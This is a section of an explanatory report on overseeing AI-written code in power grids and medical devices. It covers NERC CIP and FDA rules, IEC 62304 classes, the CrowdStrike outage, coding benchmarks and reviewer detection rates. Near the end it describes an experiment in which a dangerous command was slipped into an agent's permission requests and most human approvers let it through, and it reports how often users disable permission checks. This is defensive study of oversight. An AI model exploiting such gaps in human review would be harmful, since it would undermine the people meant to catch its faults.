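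The new version also accepts records "authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence of authorisation. One human decision could cover thousands of changes, as a single approval covers a script at Meta. NERC presumably had conventional deployment tools in mind, which repeat known steps, but its wording doesn't exclude an AI agent. An agent may write different code each time, so approving it gives much less assurance about its next change than approving a conventional tool does. A utility that relies on this provision should at least restrict the agent to named systems and kinds of change, and renew the authorisation whenever the model changes.

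The new standards will also change who decides on exceptions. At present, a utility whose old equipment can't meet certain requirements has to apply for an exception and explain how it will reduce the risk by other means. Under the new standards, it can decide for itself that a requirement exceeds its system's capability. In CIP-010-5 this applies to the 35-day search for unauthorised changes, among other duties. FERC worried that it would lose sight of these decisions, so it told NERC to write criteria for them and make utilities report them. The reports may reveal misuse later, but nobody can refuse an exception in advance because FERC did not insist on prior approval.

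| | Control centre, current rules | Control centre, from July 2028 | 80 MW solar farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must somebody authorise the filter? | Yes | Only if the utility decides that it alters a security control | No |
| Is a test required before use? | Yes | On the same condition, except in an emergency | No |
| How often must the utility look for unauthorised changes? | Every 35 days | Every 35 days, for changes to security controls | Never |
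| Would the required tests find the frozen reading? | Probably not | Probably not | No tests required |

### Guidance on AI in control systems

The most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, is voluntary. It is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of six other countries.

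The agencies hold humans responsible for safety and say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. They distinguish AI that makes recommendations from AI that directly influences control. Operators can put a recommendation through their existing change process, where a person decides whether to act on it. When AI directly influences control, a problem can get worse before anybody notices, so the agencies advise limiting that influence unless a human is in the loop.

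The agencies also want operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which a system stops using AI and reverts to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to keep the skills to run the equipment by hand, or they won't be able to use the manual option. The agencies don't give numbers for these thresholds, which would differ between a dam and a substation.

The guidance has no section on AI-written code. The closest passage covers AI that actively updates control logic, the instructions that determine how equipment responds. The agencies recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state to decide when a human steps in. They also expect vendors to sell devices with AI that can modify control, and they advise buyers to ask for details of these features and the ability to disable them.

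Their advice on alternative sensors would help with the meter filter even though a person installed it. The control centre could compare the filtered reading with one from a second meter at the other end of the line. If the two differed by more than 50 MW for a minute, the software would switch back to raw readings and alert an operator. This event trigger would catch the frozen value about a minute after the flow changed, even if nobody had spotted the fault in the code.

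An AI tool can also change after a utility has approved it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warned in September that a vendor's model update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing the CIP-010 baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect it. The first sign of a new model in a coding agent could be a different kind of mistake in its code. FERC's 2026 audit report also raised the issue of AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, which governs who may reach protected systems and information. This affects coding agents because they often need to read a system's configuration before they can change it.

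### The EU's human oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

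The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for these systems until 2 December 2027.

The Act probably does not cover ordinary code written by an AI, because it defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. The 12-line filter follows fixed rules and infers nothing when it runs. A trained model that selected which readings to accept could well be high-risk if its purpose were to protect the grid.

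Falling outside one of the Act's exclusions isn't enough to make something an AI system. A lawyer could still try to argue that the filter is one, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". An AI defined the filter's rules, so that exclusion does not literally apply. But it would be odd for a law about how systems behave to treat a fixed rule differently according to who wrote it.

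A coding agent is an AI system, but one sold for general programming is not intended as a safety component. That could change if a company offered an agent to rewrite a substation's protection logic as conditions changed. The agent would then be making safety decisions during operation, and people would need to be able to override it. More often, an agent writes code that a utility installs later, and the Act's oversight duty doesn't settle who has to read that code.

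### CrowdStrike's data update

Rules for code can also miss a change because somebody has classified it as data. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI-written code played no known part. The update was for the Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent descriptions of new threats, called Rapid Response Content, to all customers at once, and the faulty update was of this kind.

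The July update was of the second kind. CrowdStrike described such content as "configuration data" and said "it is not code or a kernel driver" (The Hacker News, 2024). That was accurate, but the data determined what CrowdStrike's code did inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the product since February. A new type of threat description had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier updates allowed any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. The July update required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the update because it was designed for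 21 values.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company as saying it released the update based on a test in March, trust in the checker, and earlier successful releases. None of the four earlier releases used the 21st field, so they weren't a fair sample. Even a fair sample of four successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%. Knight's days without trouble were similarly misleading, because its new code had not yet received any orders.

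Staged release would have worked much better for CrowdStrike than for Knight, because the faulty file crashed machines almost as soon as they received it. Sending it to 10,000 computers first would probably have exposed the problem within minutes and spared more than 99% of the machines affected. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the sensors back online.

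CrowdStrike has since required new content to pass through successive groups of computers before general release and given customers more control over when they receive it, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The company also corrected the checks on the number of fields.

Grid operators have a similar gap. CIP-010-4's baseline includes custom software but not every value that the software reads. If the meter filter kept its 100 MW limit in a settings file, an agent could change the limit to 1 MW without departing from the baseline, and the program would reject nearly every reading. Another standard, CIP-007, does require a process for testing and installing threat descriptions on high- and medium-impact systems. But a utility could hardly test CrowdStrike's content before installing it, because the company gave customers no way to delay it. An escalation rule based on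 what a change can affect would cover both the settings file and the threat description.

### Patches that can't wait

When the change is a security patch, an attacker may use the time a utility spends on staging and testing. *Project Glasswing*, an April 2026 article in the electricity trade magazine POWER, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It also cited figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks showing that the fastest AI-assisted attackers took data 25 minutes after breaking in. Utilities often take days to patch a system. The current CIP-007 allows 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or make a dated plan for reducing the risk.

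Haste has its own cost, because a faulty patch can crash the systems it is supposed to protect, as CrowdStrike's update did. An extension of the cost rule weighs the two risks against each other. Testing a patch saves p × d × L, as before, where d is now the share of faulty patches that the test catches. Each day of delay costs h × A, where h is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw that day and A is the resulting loss. Ignoring the testers' wages, the longest delay worth accepting is

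t = (p × d × L) / (h × A)

Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of disrupting a control centre at a cost of $5 million, and testing catches 80% of such faults. Testing saves $40,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $100 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day, each day's delay costs $10,000 on average, so testing is worthwhile if it takes less than four days. If attackers are already using the flaw against other utilities and the daily chance rises to 1%, the limit falls to just under an hour, so a fixed 35-day deadline fits neither case well.

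While it tests a patch, the utility can often lower h by blocking the vulnerable port or disconnecting the system from outside networks. Control centres also have backup facilities, so staff can patch the backup first, watch it for an hour and then patch the main site. This works as a small staged release if the main site can keep running and staff can reverse the patch.

CIP-010-5 lets utilities skip testing a change before use during a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". NERC's definition includes natural disasters, imminent software failures and cyber security incidents that need emergency assistance, if they affect safety or the grid's reliability. A newly published flaw that nobody has exploited at the utility probably doesn't qualify, even if it looks dangerous. The exception covers only the test, so somebody still has to authorise the patch and staff have to verify that the altered security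 controls work. A utility that expects to authorise a patch in under an hour needs a named person on call with the authority to do it.

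## Medical devices: safety classes and process risk

IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical device software, grades software by the injury a failure could cause. It was published in 2006 and amended once, in 2015, before coding agents existed. A manufacturer's duties depend on what the software does, not on who or what wrote it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate guidance for the software that manufacturers use in their factories and quality systems.

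### Three questions that set the class

The 2015 amendment, reprinted by Slovenia's standards body in SIST's *Medical device software* (2015), defines three classes. The manufacturer works out the class by asking up to three questions about the worst case:

1. Could the software contribute to a hazardous situation, meaning one that exposes people to a possible source of harm? If not, it is class A.
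2. If the software fails, do protective measures outside it keep the risk acceptable? If so, it is also class A.
3. If they don't, could the failure kill or seriously injure somebody? If not, the software is class B. If so, it is class C.

A manufacturer that skips these questions has to treat all its software as class C, according to the Johner Institute, which trains and advises device makers.

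The outside measures in the second question can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure. For example, a motor may be physically unable to turn fast enough to hurt anyone, or a second computer may check the first and intervene. A monitor inside the same software system can make the device safer but doesn't lower the class, presumably because one fault could disable both.

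A person who checks the software's output before anyone acts on it can also count as an outside measure. The manufacturer then has to verify that the check works, usually through usability tests. This requires evidence about d, the share of errors the person notices in the cost rule.

The Johner Institute points out that, as worded, Classes B and C apply when the risk is unacceptable, even though a manufacturer generally can't sell a device with an unacceptable risk. In practice, the class reflects the risk before the manufacturer counts any protection inside the software, which can then make the risk acceptable.

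### Assuming that the software fails

The second question starts from a software failure because the standard requires it. The Johner Institute quotes the rule: "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." This sets p to 1 in the cost rule, so the class depends on how bad the harm could be and what else could prevent it. A coding agent's record of faultless changes therefore doesn't lower the class, whereas Meta's RADAR relaxes its checks for sources with a good record.

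The reason, as in industrial safety, is that the likelihood of a software fault is very hard to estimate. *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, from Britain's standards body BSI, concludes that manufacturers usually have to judge these risks by severity alone.

According to the Johner Institute, the rule applies only to setting the class, though people often read more into it. It also doesn't mean that every failure hurts somebody. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* calculates the probability of harm by multiplying P1, the chance that the hazardous situation arises, by P2, the chance that it then causes harm.

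In its example, software chooses between five drugs, and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If a failure always selects drug A, P1 is 100% and P2 is 1%, so 100 of every 10,000 patients have a reaction. If a failure selects a drug at random, P1 falls to 20%, and 20 of every 10,000 patients have a reaction. Both calculations assume that the software fails every time, but it is safer to assume that a failure always selects drug A.

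### What each class requires

OpenRegulatory's *IEC 62304:2006 Mapping of Requirements to Documents* lists the standard's duties clause by clause. These are the ones that matter most for AI-written code:

| Duty | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requirements and verify them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the complete software, and retest it after changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve each change request, analyse its effect on safety and verify the change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
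| Document the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verify each unit, and test how the units work together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace hazards to possible software causes, protective measures and tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write and verify a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Plan the development standards, methods and tools | No | No | Yes |

A unit is the smallest part into which the manufacturer chooses to divide its software. Class C units must meet extra acceptance criteria. LDRA's *Verification of Medical Device Software in Compliance with IEC 62304 1:2006* (2023) mentions checks on how the code handles faults, initializes variables and behaves at the limits of its inputs.

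Even in class A, somebody has to approve a change request, so a coding agent can't decide by itself to alter a device. But that person approves the request, not the finished code, and OpenRegulatory's list doesn't separately require the approver to be independent of the author. An engineer could request a change, approve the request and let an agent write the code.

The verification duties don't necessarily require a person to read the code either. The manufacturer chooses how to verify each unit and may do so by testing, in which case it must also evaluate whether the test procedures are correct. A class C unit could apparently go into a device without anyone having read its code, as long as the design, tests and records are in order.

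Two duties for class B and C software suit AI-written code well. The first is that manufacturers must identify the kinds of defect their programming technology tends to introduce, and document evidence that these don't cause unacceptable risk. A company that uses a language model could reasonably count the model as part of that technology and include missing conditions among those defects. The second duty concerns "software of unknown provenance", such as a third-party library. If an agent adds a library, the manufacturer has to specify what the library must do and check its published list of known faults.

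The tools plan for class C software would include the language model. But IEC 62304 has no equivalent of aviation's tool qualification levels, so the plan doesn't specify how far anyone may trust the model's output.

### An insulin pump with two AI-written parts

Suppose a manufacturer has a language model write two parts of an insulin pump's software. One calculates the dose before a meal, and the other draws charts of the patient's average weekly doses for clinic visits. (The pump and its settings are invented.) The dose calculation is

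dose = carbohydrate / R + (glucose − target) / S − active insulin

R is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and S is how much one unit lowers the patient's blood glucose. Active insulin is the insulin that remains in the body from earlier doses.

A patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and R is 10, so the meal needs 6 units. Her glucose is 180 mg/dL, her target is 120 and S is 30, which adds 2 units. Of the insulin she took for a snack, 3 units are still active, so the right dose is 5 units.

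If the model leaves out the last term, the pump delivers 8 units. The extra 3 units lower her glucose by a further 90 mg/dL, to 30, which can cause a seizure or death. The code would still pass any test in which the patient had taken no insulin recently.

This calculation can contribute to a hazardous situation. The pump's hardware blocks any single dose above 15 units, but not a dose of 8. The patient has to confirm the dose on the screen, but a usability test would probably show that few patients notice an error of 3 units. No measure outside the software makes the risk acceptable and the harm could be fatal, so the calculation is class C.

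The class C duties give the manufacturer several chances to find the fault. The detailed design should contain the full formula, and somebody has to verify it. The hazard analysis should include a second dose taken too soon after the first, which calls for a test that the faulty code would fail.

The charts are less dangerous. A wrong average might prompt a doctor to change a setting, but the clinic compares the charts with blood tests first. If the manufacturer can show that this check works and judges the remaining risk acceptable, the charts are class A, provided they can't affect the dose.

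That condition fails if both parts share a processor and memory. A fault in the chart code could write past the end of a list and change R from 10 to 6. The pump would then calculate 10 units for the meal instead of 6. The hardware limit would block the 60 units calculated if R changed to 1, but it would allow the 10-unit dose. The chart code can therefore cause a fatal overdose without calculating any doses, so it has to be class C too.

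The amendment lets parts of a system carry different classes if the manufacturer gives a rationale, and its example of effective separation is running them on different processors with no shared resources. The manufacturer could give the charts their own processor and memory, with a link that carries dose records to the charts and nothing back:

| Part of the software | Shared processor and memory | Separate processors, one-way link |
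|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | C | C |
| Charts of weekly averages | C | A |
| List of today's doses | C | C |

The last row covers a different kind of history screen, one that lists today's doses. If the list omits a dose, the patient may take it again by hand, which could also be fatal. Separation doesn't lower this screen's class, because the screen itself is dangerous. The pump's software as a whole also remains class C, because a system takes the class of its highest-class part.

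With separate processors, the AI-written chart code needs requirements, system tests and change control but no unit verification, so the device could go on sale without anyone having read that code. A later change could undo the isolation that justifies this. For example, a coding agent asked to show active insulin beside the charts might let the chart processor request the figure from the dose processor. The link would then carry messages both ways, and a flood of requests could delay a dose. A script can detect any new connection between the two processors and send the change to a person.

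The manufacturer could also add an independent processor that recalculates every dose and blocks any that doesn't match its own result. This might lower the safety class of the original calculation, but the patient's safety would then depend on the checker, so the checker would need the same care the original calculation did. If the same language model wrote both programs from the same description, both might leave out active insulin.

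### The dispute over merging classes B and C

A planned second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three safety classes with two levels of process rigour. Level I would roughly correspond to class A, and Level II to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The test for Level I is still changing. Kaestner, who is helping to write the new edition, and Furlong say in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that software would qualify if it was very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) describes a stricter test from the project's design specification, under which Level I software can't contribute to a hazardous situation.

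The merger would mostly affect class B. Mannion (2025), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, warns that class B software would take on class C's requirements, so its manufacturers would have significant work to do on their existing documents. The Johner Institute has little sympathy with efforts to stay out of class C. It argues that leaving out detailed design or unit testing is unprofessional anyway, and that arguing about the class can take longer than a lower class would save. It recommends developing all device software to class C. (Both firms sell advice on complying with the standard.)

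Not all the national committees like the design specification either, though a majority accepts it, Kaestner says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*. The project team is reluctant to depart from it because an earlier attempt at a second edition failed for lack of consensus. Members of a German committee have discussed getting around the merger of classes B and C by letting a manufacturer's development plan in effect recreate them inside Level II.

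The merger would affect AI-written code mainly by requiring a detailed design where class B requires none. This would be less burdensome than Mannion's warning suggests, because language models can draft the document in minutes. But a design that a model derives from finished code is nearly useless as a check. For the faulty pump, it would describe a formula that omits active insulin, and the code would match it. The manufacturer gets more protection if a person approves the design before the model writes any code.

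Kaestner and Furlong list other new duties. Both levels would require documentation of the verification methods and of how independent the checks are, and Level II would require static code review. These duties may matter more for AI-written code than the merger, since documenting independence would at least show when an engineer had approved an agent's work with no one else checking it.

The probability rule would change too. Manufacturers would still assume that the software contains defects, but they could assume a lower likelihood of failure if they justified it. Without a figure, they would have to assume the highest likelihood. A good record could then help justify a lower one. If 10,000 pumps each deliver five doses a day, 60 days without a failure would show, by the rule of three, with 95% confidence that fewer than one dose in a million goes wrong. However, each new version of the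 calculation would need a new count.

### When the second edition is due

In March 2025, Mannion gave August 2026 as the proposed date for the new edition, and the engineering company Critical Software at first announced the same date. In a later article, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, the company expected publication in late 2026 or early 2027 and wrote that the final-draft stage had begun in May.

The Johner Institute reported on 2 July 2026 that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was about to issue a second committee draft, an earlier stage than the one Critical Software described. The institute did not expect a final draft until 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029. The International Electrotechnical Commission's own forecast was October 2028.

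The later dates are much more likely to be right. Kaestner, who has inside knowledge of the project, also described it as working through comments on a committee draft and hoped to finish by 2028. IntuitionLabs still called the edition a draft when it updated its page on 22 October 2026. Such a project can be dropped even after its draft reaches the public enquiry stage, as the entry for IEC's *Health software* (2021) shows.

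Manufacturers can claim conformity only with a published edition, so classes A, B and C will probably apply for at least another year or two. The new edition wouldn't settle much about AI-written code. Its AI annex covers health software that contains AI, and in the July 2026 working draft it added no mandatory requirements, according to IntuitionLabs. The scope published in BSI's *Medical device software* also leaves out validation of software tools used to design devices.

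### Software in the factory

A correctly programmed pump can still be dangerous if the factory builds it incorrectly. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), issued on 3 February, covers software that manufacturers use in production or in their quality systems. It is guidance, so manufacturers may meet the underlying regulations in other ways.

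Under the guidance, a feature of such software has a "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. The failure must be reasonably foreseeable but need not be likely. A power cut counts, for example, because one may well happen at some point in the system's life. Like IEC 62304's probability rule, this stops a manufacturer from avoiding scrutiny by arguing that a failure is rare.

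The FDA generally treats software features as high risk if they control an essential temperature or accept products with little human review, but not if they collect data for people to review. It also puts automated change control in the lower-risk group. That makes sense for software that passes requests to the right manager, but less so for an AI tool that decides which changes to safety-critical equipment can skip review.

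In one of the FDA's examples, a feature's risk rating depends on whether a person checks the result. A system automatically reorders materials and delivers them to the production line. In the first version, a qualified person checks the materials before use. A mix-up would be a quality problem, but the person should reject the wrong materials, so the feature isn't high risk. In the second version, the software also checks the materials, without human review before use, so the feature is high risk.

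The example assumes the person notices the mix-up. If two materials look alike and have similar labels, the check may catch very few errors, which would make the first version nearly as dangerous as the second. The FDA doesn't ask for a measured detection rate here.

For high-risk features, the guidance suggests more rigorous testing, such as scripted tests with written steps and expected results. Someone independent reviews and approves the test plan "when appropriate". For other features, testers can explore the software without a script and summarize what they tried. Both kinds of testing need a record of the intended use, the risk analysis, any problems found, and who tested the software and when. Manufacturers can do less if other controls would catch a failure. For instance, a factory that measures how much insulin every finished pump delivers needs less evidence about the program that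 calibrates the pump motors.

A change to factory software also has to go to the FDA if the device has premarket approval, which the agency requires for most products in its highest-risk class. If the change could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the manufacturer should submit a 30-day notice. Otherwise it may be able to wait for its annual report. A coding agent's one-line edit to the program controlling a critical temperature could therefore trigger a 30-day notice.

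The guidance explicitly covers AI tools used in production or quality systems, as did the previous version, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*. It is less clear about a coding agent that writes production software but never runs in production itself. The closest example is a debugger, a tool that helps programmers find faults, which the FDA says isn't subject to quality system obligations if the developer removes all its content before the software goes into use. A coding agent's output stays in the software, so the manufacturer has to validate that code for its intended use, even if it doesn't have to validate the agent.

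The guidance excludes software in the device. It applies when an agent writes the program the factory uses to calibrate the pump, but not when an agent writes the pump's dose calculation.

### What the FDA asks to see about device software

For software in the device, the FDA has two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. The Enhanced level applies if a failure of any software function could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer has to judge this risk without counting any protective measures, whereas under IEC 62304 it counts those outside the software.

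The pump would need Enhanced documentation even if an independent checker lowered the safety class of its dose calculation to A under IEC 62304. The manufacturer would have to send the FDA its software design specification and its detailed unit and integration tests. At the Basic level, it could keep the design specification on file and submit less detail about its tests.

The levels determine only which documents the manufacturer submits, and according to the Johner Institute, the FDA expects the same documents to exist at either level. A company that sells in the United States therefore gains less from a low IEC class than it might expect from the table of duties, and leaving AI-written code without a documented design could cause trouble later.

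### Software that hospitals write themselves

Most of a hospital's own software falls outside these rules. IEC 62304 currently covers medical device software, which doesn't include booking or staff rota systems. The FDA's production guidance is for device manufacturers, not for hospitals that only use the devices.

A hospital that writes its own insulin dose calculator may have made a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without the usual certification if they meet certain conditions, which include having a quality management system and justifying why they aren't using a product already on the market. The relevant safety requirements still apply, and following IEC 62304 would be an obvious way to show that the software meets them.

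The draft second edition would cover "health software" more broadly, including hospital information systems and electronic health records. Critical Software expects it to include programs that pass data between hospital systems. That may be true of products sold for that purpose, but BSI's text applies to software from a manufacturer and excludes configuration and integration with other systems after release. A script that a hospital writes to connect two systems it has bought would probably not be covered.

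Scripts that copy data between hospital systems are easy to write with a coding agent, and they can do serious harm. Suppose one copies patients' weights from the admissions system, which records pounds, into the pharmacy system, which uses kilograms. A 70-kilogram patient would be recorded as weighing 154 kilograms, and any drug dosed by weight would be given at 2.2 times the correct dose. IEC 62304 would probably not require anyone to classify, review or test the script, so the hospital needs its own rule requiring a second person to check any code that handles a value used for dosing. It could also set the pharmacy system to hold a prescription and alert a pharmacist when a patient's weight differs by more than 20% from the last one on record.

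## How often AI-written changes are wrong and how often reviewers notice

When a hospital asks a second person to check dosing code, the risk of an error getting through depends on p, the chance that the code is wrong, and d, the chance that the second person notices. The examples so far have mostly assumed that d is 50%. But in a test by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, people approving an agent's commands stopped a clearly dangerous one only 13.6% of the time. Estimates of p range from a fraction of a percent to about half, mostly because researchers count different things as faults.

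### Changes that a maintainer would reject

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept an AI's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they can write good code. Each task gives an agent a copy of a real project and one problem to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent hasn't seen with a maintainer's own criteria. The grading covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

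Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version in October, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The table combines Cognition's scores with newer ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 49.1% |
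| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | | 41.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 32.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% means that at most 50.9% of its changes failed a blocking criterion, one serious enough to stop a merge. Those changes score zero, and every other change gets a weighted score of up to 100% for the criteria it meets. A sound change with thin tests might get 80%. If the changes that passed averaged 80%, then 61% passed and 39% failed.

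Some of those failures would never hurt a user. For example, a maintainer may reject a change because it duplicates a function the project already has. Other failures are real bugs, as when an agent fixes a fault where the request mentions it but leaves the same fault in a parallel piece of code.

Human-written code might not do very well by these standards either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's audits often found subtle cases that the merged code handled wrongly, though not every difference corrects a fault. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code.

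### Why a benchmark rate isn't an organisation's fault rate

Kimi K3's score fell from 44.2% to 17.7% when Cognition changed the tasks, while Opus 5.5 lost only nine points. A model therefore has no single fault rate that a company could look up for the cost rule. The rate also goes out of date quickly. On the same version of the benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1.

Rates can vary almost as much within one company. Snowflake, which sells a data platform, asked agents to recreate 65 changes that its engineers had already merged, working from a description of each. Each new version was checked against the tests that had shipped with the original change. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports a pass rate of 80% for changes in Java alone and 55% for changes that spanned Java and C++. A single company-wide estimate of p would therefore be too high for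 the Java-only changes and too low for those that also involved C++.

Snowflake built its own benchmark because the public ones were so different from its work. The projects in SWE-bench, a well-known public benchmark, have about 3,000 source files each, while Snowflake's main codebase has 63,000. The most successful agent solved 62 of the Snowflake benchmark's 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts. That is encouraging, but it only helps a company that can tell which attempt is right, and a new change doesn't come with a finished set of hidden tests to check this.

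Benchmarks also grade changes as the agent submits them, before a company's tests and reviewers send some of the bad ones back. The error rate should be lower among released changes, which are the ones that lose the company money. Meta's 0.17% incident rate from 2023, for example, covers changes that had passed all of its checks, and people wrote most of that code.

L has to refer to the same faults as the rate a company uses. Suppose a maintainer would reject 400 out of 1,000 AI-written changes, and two of the 1,000 would cause incidents costing $50,000 each. The expected loss from incidents is $100 per change. A team that multiplied the 40% rejection rate by $50,000 would get $20,000 per change, which is 200 times too high, and would probably conclude that everything needs review.

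Security flaws need a separate count. Insecure code can pass every functional test and run for years before anyone exploits it, so Snowflake's pass rate and Meta's incident rate would both leave out most of these flaws. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches but combines them with other work in its headline score. Siddiq and colleagues tested security separately, but only on older or smaller models. A flaw may also become more dangerous after release, because better AI tools make attackers more likely to find it.

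### What people notice when an agent asks permission

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or editing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The 97% approval rate can't be used to estimate d unless we know which commands were dangerous, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

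In an experiment for Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with an AI agent in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 14%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

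Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it used the finding to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. On the other hand, the commands were short and obviously dangerous, and a missing condition in a 300-line change is much harder to see, even for someone who is trying. The experiment measured quick decisions about commands, so 13.6% isn't an estimate of how many faults a careful code review finds, but it does show how little protection a required human approval can give.

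The human approvals added very little to the automated check. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16. So a company can't assume that reviewers will catch faults at their average rate after an earlier check, because the faults that remain are probably harder to spot.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, so this isn't a detection rate either. But people do push back on decisions they understand and care about. Reviewers may therefore pay more attention if an escalation path sends them the design of a change rather than 200 separate steps.

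In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation that requires approval for every command should check that its developers' settings enforce this.

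### Automation bias, volume and size

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong change because the agent's summary is confidently worded, or to miss a fault because an automated reviewer didn't flag it. Tools that highlight risky lines could cause the second mistake, since a reviewer may read the highlighted lines closely and skim the rest.

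Anthropic's result may be partly due to automation bias, but the experiment can't distinguish that from boredom or habit. A test that could would show some testers the same commands under a human colleague's name. If those testers refused equally few commands, the problem would be the constant requests rather than misplaced trust in AI.

The number of requests in a session seems to matter. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue had to assume a decline like this, and the experiment provides two rough measurements of it.

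Given those two points, sending fewer requests to the user can stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, danger is equally likely throughout, and the user stops 17% of dangerous requests in the first 50 and 5% after that. The user stops 11% overall. If a filter instead approves the 75 safest requests automatically, and the remaining 25 contain 90% of the dangerous ones, the user stops 17% of those, or about 15% of all dangerous requests, while reading a quarter as many requests.

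Code reviewers probably also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, as radiologists and airport baggage screeners tend to do with their own targets, partly because they get used to finding nothing. If so, d will fall as coding agents improve and p falls, and the expected loss from released faults will shrink more slowly than the agents' fault rate.

It is less clear whether reviewers of AI-written code are paying less attention over time. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects on GitHub accept agents' changes several times faster than people's and discuss them less, even per line of code. Yet the share of agents' changes that nobody reviews has fallen sharply. They contrast this with a study by Yu and others, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes now get a review but each review is shallower.

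Larger changes make the problem worse. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the number of defects reviewers find depends on a change's size and how widely it is spread across files. When changes double in length, as they roughly have at Meta, a reviewer has to read twice as fast or spend twice as long. Under the cost rule, reading faster lowers d and spending longer doubles c, and either one raises the threshold. Splitting a large change helps only if each part makes sense alone, since a fault in how two parts interact may not be visible in either.

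### Meta's trial of an extra reviewer

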